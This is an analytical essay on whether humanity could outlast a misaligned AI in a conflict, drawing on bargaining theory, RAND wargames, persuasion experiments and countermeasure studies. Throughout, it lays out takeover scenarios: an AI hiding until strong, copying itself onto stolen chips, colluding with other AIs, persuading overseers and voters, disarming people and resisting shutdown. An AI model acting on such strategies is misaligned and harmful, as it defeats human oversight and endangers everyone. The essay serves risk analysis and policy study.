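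The argument may not apply to every advanced AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend their assumption that any superintelligence built soon would necessarily have long-term goals. A system might be excellent at answering questions honestly and have no goal beyond giving the next answer. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to finish a report by Friday would have no stake in a conflict after that deadline.

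This is a good objection to the claim that any superintelligence would fight for survival, but it is less reassuring as a forecast. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), an otherwise sceptical review of the book, notes that businesses are already trying to build more autonomous, goal-directed agents because they might be useful and profitable. To run a project for a year, an agent has to keep some goal for that long.

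Copies of one AI might also have no interest in common. Suppose a thousand companies each use a copy of the same model, and each copy has the goal of helping its own company beat the others. A copy would lose nothing if people deleted its rivals, and might benefit. The copies would form one side in a war only if they shared some goal about the world as a whole.

If the copies did share a goal, they might hold together better than any human army. The Afghan army dissolved because each soldier compared his chance of dying in battle with his chance of dying after surrendering. A copy that cared only about the common goal would accept deletion whenever that helped the others, so offers of safe passage wouldn't tempt it.

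Researchers have also proposed giving an AI the main goal of being switched off. This would remove the usual reason to resist shutdown, but the AI might threaten people until they switched it off.

If an AI has lasting goals and its copies share them, neither side's stake is limited. Mack would call such a war symmetric, like the world wars, and neither side would gain by waiting for the other to tire. The AI would have to wear down people's means of resisting, or convince them they could safely give in.

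### Goldstein's reasons to expect a war

Two sides with everything to lose have a strong reason to make a deal, and most conflicts of interest never become wars. Goldstein asks why a conflict between humanity and an AI might, using the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1 and fighting destroys part of it.

Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. If the war would destroy 90 per cent of the pot, it is worth only 0.05 to each, and almost any division is better for both. High stakes therefore make more deals acceptable in this model. Goldstein argues that three problems could still prevent a deal.

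The two sides might disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and people think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning while the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, then war seems worth 0.72 of the total to people and 0.48 to the AI. Those shares add up to 1.2, so no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from war. With the same losses, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 125 per cent.

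Goldstein thinks humanity and an AI would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of victory. No AI has fought humanity, so there is no record to consult. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win, and people can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, which in effect puts humanity's chance of victory at 100 per cent.

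Goldstein's other two problems could cause a war even if both sides agreed on their chances of winning. One is that the balance of power is changing. Imagine that people and an AI bargain in two rounds, each over a pot worth 1. If people fight in the first round and win, they keep both pots, less the 20 per cent that the war destroys. Suppose their chance of winning is 90 per cent in the first round but only 10 per cent in the second.

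Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to people. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.72 of the second pot, because it could expect that much from a war, leaving people with at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave them all of the first pot, they would get at most 1.28, so they should attack. The AI would much rather have peace, since war now is worth only 0.16 to it, but it can't make a promise that its stronger future self would have reason to keep.

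A gentler shift wouldn't have this effect. If people's chance fell from 80 per cent to 30, war now would be worth 1.28 and waiting could be worth up to 1.44. This is why Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability. He also points out that some compromises would shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch, for example, would be weaker in every later dispute. He compares the off switch to the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would have given whoever held it a decisive advantage.

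The last problem could make a war more destructive once it began. Countries often limit their wars by observing obvious boundaries, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if a side is at least 50 per cent sure the other will too.

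Such trust is hard to build when the two sides have so little in common. An AI might have no civilians, cities or prisoners that people could agree to spare. Biological weapons wouldn't hurt it, and its data centres might be inside human cities. "Limited" here refers to how the sides fight, whereas Mack uses it for what they have at stake. Britain and Germany, for example, fought for their survival in the Second World War but didn't use poison gas against each other's troops. Without any boundaries of this kind, a war between people and an AI could be total both in what is at stake and in how it is fought.

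Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, and property rights or citizenship for AIs. He even suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. One side would then have a home to withdraw to, which the AI case otherwise lacks. But the AIs would also have a secure base in which to grow stronger, so without an effective cap on their growth, this could worsen the problem of shifting power.

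Goldstein treats each side as a single rational actor and leaves out domestic politics, which is Mack's entire explanation. Goldstein's model is therefore more useful for explaining why a war would start than why one side would stop fighting. He also limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. A far more powerful AI would have little reason to bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with the ants on a path because stepping on them takes almost no effort.

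### Would the war last long enough to tire anyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to be far above human level, and they title their chapter on the conflict "We'd Lose". They compare humanity to an Aztec warrior who sees a Spanish ship and laughs at the suggestion that the people aboard might kill by pointing sticks. According to Kraus, they also compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. In *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call the hope of finding a fatal flaw "Hollywood logic". The defence analyst Paul Scharre is similarly pessimistic and asks in BBC Science Focus whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans.

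If they're right, interest asymmetry is irrelevant. Mack's process takes years of mounting losses, and humanity would be defeated before anyone could tire of fighting.

Humanity might be in danger even if no single AI were much smarter than a person. If developing a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second, the computers that developed it could then run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. Both computing figures are rough guesses, but even if the number of copies were ten times too high, they would still outnumber every army in the world.

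AIs in that position would have little reason to harass people the way guerrillas do. If their numbers grew every month, they could do useful work and cause no trouble until they were strong enough to win. People would have no casualties to protest about, and probably wouldn't know that a conflict had begun.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a common comparison, since small expeditions with better weapons and organisation overthrew empires of millions. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 and took the Aztec capital in 1521. The Aztecs had far more at stake than Spain, which could easily have survived his failure, but the war ended too quickly for Spain to tire of it.

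Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed much of the population. The conquest is therefore better evidence that a small force can win by recruiting people from a divided society than that cleverness alone beats numbers. It's also easy to forget the expeditions that failed. In the year Cortés won, Magellan attacked the island of Mactan with a few dozen men and died there.

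Kraus doubts that intelligence turns into power so easily. Better security could stop an AI from stealing a copy of itself or getting into a biology laboratory, and simpler AI systems could watch a more powerful one for signs of plotting. He thinks a moderately superhuman AI might also struggle to invent decisive new weapons quickly.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar doubt about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* says he accepts the rest of the scenario for the sake of argument and challenges only the last steps, in which the AI defeats humanity. Another commenter replies that nobody would have the skill to build the necessary defences until 2028, when the AI might already be undermining the people building them.

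No real case supports either side of this argument. A long war seems likely only with an AI that is good enough at hiding to survive but not strong enough to win quickly. An AI that kept improving might soon become strong enough to do so.

### Could people exhaust an AI that had already won?

If the AI had taken control and some people resisted, it would be the strong side, and the resisters would be in the position of Mack's insurgents, facing destruction and with every reason to keep fighting. They would still probably fail to wear down the AI's will, because it would have no voters to punish it and no conscripts to desert. Guerrillas also depend on some restraint by their enemy, as the Boers did, and an AI indifferent to people would face no protests over how it fought.

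An occupier that profits from staying may outlast a long resistance, as Spain did in Peru. After Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in 1532, some of the Incas retreated to the mountains of Vilcabamba and held out until 1572. The Spanish could have gone home, but Peruvian silver more than paid for the occupation. An AI that used the Earth's energy and materials would also profit from staying, and if its factories kept multiplying, the damage from human resistance would matter less each year.

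An AI that calculated well would also have estimated these losses before it started, so it wouldn't have begun a fight it expected to give up. Such an AI would change its plans in response to resistance only if it learned something new, such as that people could still reach power lines it had thought were safe.

It might then leave some people alone. Suppose that hunting down the last 50,000 people in the mountains would take 100 units of resources, while their raids destroy 1 unit a year. An AI that expected to need the Earth for only thirty more years would save 70 units by ignoring them. Those people would survive for the time being, but they wouldn't regain control of the world.

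People would have more power over an AI that still needed them. Mack says his mechanism can work for insurgents who use only nonviolent methods, and strikes can hurt a ruler who depends on the strikers. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI wouldn't kill the people running its power stations if that would cut off its own electricity. They expect it to replace those people with machines as soon as it can, partly because anyone who runs a power station can also switch it off. A strike would therefore have to happen before the AI replaced the workers.

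Nuclear weapons might also give the AI a reason to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could protect itself by burying its machines, although radioactivity would make precise electronics harder to make. They think this would give the AI a motive to disarm people first. A threat that could deter an AI might therefore provoke it to attack sooner, especially if it could find the weapons.

All this treats the AI as one mind. If the victors were many systems with different goals, they would have to divide up computers and energy, and they could quarrel over a campaign against people that used a lot of both. They would then resemble the factions inside Portugal's dictatorship, which also had no voters to fear. Exhaustion would have some chance of working, though the faction that wanted to stop might just want to spend the energy on something else.

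Some sceptics doubt that a war would have a human side and an AI side. Kraus points out that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appeared, and many might oppose any single system that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents loyal, and that the agents could make a deal among themselves that left people out. Kraus answers that imperfect loyalty might be enough to keep them from all colluding. Goldstein would make such collusion less likely by building AIs with very different designs and giving each a strong attachment to an existing country.

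Countries with loyal AIs could still fight one another. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an American AI taking control of the country's defences in 2030 and a Chinese AI responding within twelve hours. Their rules forbid them to harm people, so they destroy each other's machines. Within hours almost all advanced technology stops working, and the survivors are living as people did in the seventeenth century, without knowing which side won.

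## Would people act as though survival were at stake?

People will fight a threat to humanity's survival only if they notice it and believe in it. Sri Lankans never doubted that the Tamil Tigers existed, but people facing a misaligned AI might not know for weeks, or ever, that they had an enemy. Those who did know might think the danger was small, or that somebody else would deal with it. Like any side that doubts how much it has at stake, they might give up far sooner than the danger warranted.

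### What officials did in a simulated attack

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Infinite Potential*. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

At the start, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

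| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down computer networks worldwide at once | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China near Taiwan while asking for its help in locking down networks. The players found some steps worth taking whoever was guilty, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But an AI that planted evidence against China could direct the two countries' willingness to fight at each other. After the apartment bombings of 1999, most Russians supported a second war in Chechnya, though nobody has settled who planted the bombs.

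The second half of the exercise was set a week later, when the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and taking control of factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted. All four groups now wanted to counterattack and to cooperate with China. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

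The players were willing to fight but doubted they had the means. They rated the government's ability to shut down vulnerable machines as poor. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and they would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran the machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

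The players also disagreed about what ordinary people should do. In the two groups that discussed this, some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In every run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI because they thought defending against such attacks would probably require it. So officials who agree that they are fighting an AI may still disagree about whether to keep developing AI.

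Four two-hour games are weak evidence of how a real government would behave. About fifty people took part, and roughly two thirds were analysts rather than current or former officials. One group of twelve included nine junior analysts. RAND mostly invited people who knew about AI or were interested in it, so they may have accepted the idea of a rogue AI more readily than a typical cabinet would. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and nobody played the Chinese government, which might have refused to cooperate.

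The exercise was also easier than a real crisis in two ways. The players had confirmation that AI agents were responsible, which a real committee might never get, and the exercise ended after one imaginary week, before anyone could tire of the emergency. Unlike the agents in the exercise, a patient AI would probably avoid killing 26 people.

### Losing control without a war

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI plotted against them. They say economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because neither can run without people. For over a century, about 60 per cent of America's national income has gone to workers, so workers have money to spend and businesses make what they want to buy. Governments tax the results of citizens' work, so they need to keep citizens working.

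If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to care what its citizens wanted. Competition would push everyone to rely on AI, because a company that insisted on having people make its decisions would be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to return to human labor. The companies that gained the most could spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

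For a while, people might be better off. They could own shares or receive welfare payments, and the economy could grow quickly while their say in it shrank. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

People might never resist if they lose control gradually. Suppose they value control over their future at 1,000 and lose it in a hundred steps worth 10 each, and that blocking any one step would mean giving up growth they value at 15. No single step is worth blocking, yet after a hundred steps they have no control left. If they could see where the first step led, and if blocking it would end the whole process, they would block it, because they would be giving up 15 to keep 1,000.

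But one company or country can't end the process alone. If it refuses to use AI, it loses the 15 and its competitors take the step anyway. It is in much the same position as the Afghan soldier who couldn't save the republic by staying at his post.

This path does not require an enemy, but a misaligned AI that made itself useful could exploit it to gain control while people got richer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But the process could take decades, and a recession or an angry electorate could interrupt it. A small step for humanity can also greatly affect one person. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who can already picture self-driving trucks running on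 the interstate day and night. He has strong reason to resist long before humanity as a whole is in danger.

If enough people lose their jobs, they may well fight back. But a government could satisfy many of them with generous payments, which would solve their immediate problem while leaving AI in control of the work.

### Would a visible disaster unite people?

A more hopeful view is that some AI will cause an obvious disaster before any AI is strong enough to win, and that frightened people will then act together. The first AI to attack people might well do it badly. Every group of RAND's players wanted to work with China once it knew that AI agents were responsible, which gives this view some support.

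What people say in peacetime can also be a poor guide to what they will do in a war. In February 1933, students at the Oxford Union, a debating society, voted 275 to 153 never to fight for king and country. When war began six years later, many Oxford students volunteered.

Covid-19 is a less encouraging example. It killed millions of people and threatened every country, but governments outbid one another for masks, and China and the United States blamed each other for the virus. Countries cooperated much better over the ozone layer. In 1987, only two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, they agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Industry could develop affordable substitutes, which helped. If stopping a dangerous AI meant giving up a technology that whole economies relied on, governments might behave more as they did in the pandemic.

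A disaster might also warn people about the wrong kind of AI. If a clumsy system crashed a power grid, people would learn to fear clumsy systems. They might respond by restricting all powerful AI, which would help, or they might fix that one fault and carry on. An AI that planned carefully would try to avoid giving any such warning.

### What Americans want in 2026

Polls suggest that many Americans already see a danger. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five high-quality surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent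 more excited than concerned.

People can say they are "somewhat concerned" without giving anything up, though. A much better test of will is the question Ifop asked the French during the Algerian war, which was whether they would pay higher taxes to restore peace there. Quinnipiac University came closer to this when it asked about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", which 86 per cent supported. But slower development is hardly a sacrifice for people who already want it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view and only 8 per cent think development is too slow.

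When Quinnipiac University offered a choice of policies, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Many people evidently think the danger is real but don't feel they are in an emergency.

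People also disagree about what the danger is. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent said they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears criminals or foreign governments may want more powerful AI on their own side.

People's behaviour is also less cautious than their opinions. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more afraid of what AI will do. One person who stops using a chatbot gives up something useful without making humanity safer, so using AI while fearing it isn't necessarily hypocritical.

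The fear is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If only one side takes the threat seriously, the country could divide politically in the way Mack describes, with each election changing how hard it resists. Still, 54 per cent of Republicans in Labow's figures think AI is developing too fast, so a broad coalition is possible.

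Some people inside the industry want to slow down too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

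David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that a company was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford expensive tests more easily than a new competitor. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be necessary, so we can't judge from this objection how dangerous AI is.

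Distrust of AI companies could still make the threat harder to believe. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. If the leaders announced that they had discovered one of their systems trying to escape control, many people might take the warning for advertising or a plea for favourable laws.

Safety also competes with other goals. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same about protecting workers, most say it about economic growth, and nearly half say it about competing with China. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. These competing priorities resemble the argument over "guns or butter" that Mack expects in a limited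 war, and are very different from Britain's response to Nazi Germany.

Britain was already at war when it formed its coalition government, and nobody has attacked the United States with a rogue AI. The comparison would be more worrying if people still balanced safety against growth after such an attack. For now, a leader who believes China is the greater threat to the country's survival will want to build AI faster, even if a misaligned AI is in fact more dangerous.

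### Could an AI talk people out of resisting?

The insurgents Mack studied influenced voters in Paris and Washington mostly by fighting on and inflicting losses. An AI could also argue directly with millions of voters at once.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI is. In their first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political. In a second experiment, some of the debaters who had served as human persuaders returned after coaching.

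| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

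The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is mildly reassuring, because a loyal AI could answer a hostile one just as quickly, if people were willing to listen to both.

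Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people in conditions closer to ordinary life. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

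Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument using the American midterm elections. One campaign had chatbots text voters, and only 1.7 per cent replied. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who lost badly, spent about 90 per cent of that. The election result had too many causes to prove much about the advertisements, but the reply rate is good evidence that most people ignore uninvited chatbots.

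But people do start conversations with chatbots. Someone alarmed by the news might ask one whether AI is really dangerous, and the AI could then make its case openly to a person who wanted an answer. Neither experiment covered this subject. People might discount what an AI said in its own defence, or they might trust an assistant that had given them good advice for years.

Covert persuasion might also work better for a patient AI than the small effect suggests. If opinion kept moving by 1 point every eight weeks, it would move by 6 or 7 points in a year, enough to change many elections. But it could just as easily stop after the first few weeks, and the experiment was too short to tell.

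An AI's lies can persuade people as effectively as the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI discuss conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, so a misled public could recover if someone noticed the deception in time. Telling the AI to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but a misaligned AI might ignore that instruction.

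If an AI convinced people that the danger was half as great as they had thought, it would roughly halve how long they were willing to fight. It wouldn't have to persuade them to like it or to surrender. It might not need to reach the public at all. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could try to persuade the people whose job is to check it. RAND's players badly wanted faster analysis of who had attacked them, and real officials in that position might well ask an AI for it.

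## Could humanity keep up the fight, and whom would delay favour?

If people recognised a misaligned AI as a threat to their survival and neither side would give in, the war would go on until one side ran out of the means to fight. Sri Lanka and Russia won wars like this because they could replace their losses and their enemies couldn't. Humanity would start with far more of almost everything, but the AI, being software, could copy itself in minutes.

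### What each side could lose and replace

Humanity has about eight billion people, nearly all the world's industry and all of its land. A new soldier takes eighteen years to grow up, but humanity could lose a great many people before a lack of them alone decided the war. Before that, it would probably run short of things like electricity, transport for food, and engineers who can run a network under attack.

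A new copy of an AI costs almost nothing to make, but it needs a chip to run on, and the chip needs electricity, cooling and eventual replacement. So the number of copies that can run depends on hardware, which for now people make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that two years' output of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. Factories can make only as many of these chips as the supply of one kind of memory allows.

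The chips are also in relatively few places. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Those two governments could therefore cut off most of an AI's supply if they agreed to. Large data centres are much easier to find than the Tamil Tigers' cargo ships, because the biggest use as much electricity as a city. But governments lose track of chips even in peacetime. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia.

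An AI in hiding would have much the same problem as a guerrilla army such as the Tamil Tigers, who concentrated their forces and lost them. If the AI spread itself over thousands of hijacked machines, it would be hard to find, but it would run slowly and have trouble coordinating. It could do far more in one big data centre, but people could cut the power.

People might also learn more from a captured copy of the AI than Russia learned from Chechen defectors. They could run the copy thousands of times on an isolated computer. Because the copies would be more alike than the fighters in any human insurgency have been, whatever fooled one would probably fool the others too, until the AI changed them.

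At first, an AI would also need human helpers, including power station staff, data centre technicians and thousands of skilled workers in chip factories. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, suggests that an AI might need to be able to survive without human maintainers before it could threaten humanity's existence.

### When the weak side's numbers grow

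In the earlier replacement example, insurgents with 10,000 fighters lost 500 a month, recruited 200, and ran out in about 33 months. An AI's recruitment could grow with its size, because every copy could help steal computing power for more copies. Suppose an AI starts with 10,000 running copies and people delete 500 a month. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| New copies each month | Copies people delete each month | Result |
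|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | None left after about 33 months |
| 4% of existing copies | 500 | None left after about 41 months |
| 6% of existing copies | 500 | About 63,000 copies after five years |
| 6% of existing copies | 500, rising 2% a month from the start | None left after about 42 months |
| 6% of existing copies | 500, rising 2% a month after two years | About 47,000 copies after five years, and growing |

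The AI dies out if it grows at 4 per cent and escapes if it grows at 6 per cent, because 5 per cent growth on 10,000 copies would exactly replace the 500 that people delete. People can still win against the faster AI if they keep getting better at finding copies, though the AI's numbers would rise for more than a year before they fell. During that time people would seem to be losing, and some would want to give up even though they were going to win.

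They also have to start improving early. With these numbers, they still win if they wait a year, although it takes them nearly six more years. If they wait two years, they are too late, because the AI has about 15,000 copies by then and is growing too fast for them to catch up.

This arithmetic is probably too favourable to humanity, because it treats the last copy as no more important than the others. An AI that has lost 9,999 of its 10,000 copies can start again from the one that remains, or from a file on a disk that nobody has found, whereas an insurgency with one fighter left is finished. People would have to keep searching, and paying for the search, for years after the danger seemed to be over.

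They could run AI agents of their own, though. If people ran 100 million loyal agents and the rogue AI had stolen enough computing power to run a million, the loyal agents would outnumber the rogue ones a hundred to one, a far bigger advantage than Sri Lanka's army had over the Tigers. But that advantage depends on the agents being loyal, and they might share the rogue AI's goals if it were a copy of the model that most companies already used.

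### Three extreme measures

Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined three measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that each sends out an electromagnetic pulse. Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do to data centres, since ordinary building materials block much of a pulse and the only real test would be an attack. As an extreme illustration, Vermeer calculates that it would take about 150 explosions to reach a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses. The pulses might wreck the power grids that people depend on and leave a well-shielded AI running. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear war, and might fire back.

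Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it has no central off switch. Engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail, and a shutdown would require control over companies and organisations in many countries. A capable AI might find other routes, such as satellites and private cables. People would also lose much of what they use to run banks, emergency services, traffic and power stations. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

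Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would spread and use up computing power to leave less for the rogue AI. Others would try to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, and they would do the least harm to the systems people depend on. They might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had only the machines it could steal. But nobody has built them, and a program free enough to beat a rogue AI might itself escape control. An off switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

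He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI, so his paper doesn't show that people would be helpless. It still makes a strong case for planning with other countries beforehand, since a government that has to act alone within days has mostly bad choices.

His warning that the cure could be worse than the disease also affects the argument about stakes. Suppose officials think a rogue AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, an expected loss of 400 million lives. A pulse attack would halve that chance, but the blackouts would certainly kill 300 million people. Counting the remaining risk to the survivors, the expected loss would rise to about 490 million lives, so attacking would be worse. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent and the attack still halved it, attacking would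 be better, with an expected loss of about 685 million lives instead of 800 million.

Some people would accept the attack even in the first case, because they care most about the human species surviving. Others, who also believe that survival is at stake, would refuse to kill 300 million people to prevent something that probably wouldn't happen. People facing an existential threat can therefore be willing to bear enormous losses but unwilling to use a particular weapon, if it threatens the lives they are trying to save.

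The attack would also reduce humanity's ability to keep fighting, because people who had destroyed their own power grid would have to fight any surviving copies of the AI without grid power.

### What an AI could gain by waiting

AI is improving quickly, and there is some evidence that the improvement is speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures on the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well models predict text they haven't seen before, and it falls as they get better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation organisation METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since, by about 0.156 a year.

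The recent rate may not last. LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up this part of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. That average is a little under 0.05 a year, roughly twice the old pace.

Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So AI was also improving in the slow years in ways this measure doesn't capture, and the sevenfold figure probably exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,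 reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

A broader estimate is lower but still large. METR estimated that AI was progressing at Anthropic at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

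Models still do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked several models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI fighting a long secret war would have to make many judgements with little feedback, so this weakness could matter more than its mathematics scores.

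Falling costs would help an AI that was short of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Some of this fall may come from competition between companies, which wouldn't help an AI on stolen machines. But part of it comes from better models and chips, so an AI that could copy the improvements would get more from the same hardware every year. The hardware is improving too. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

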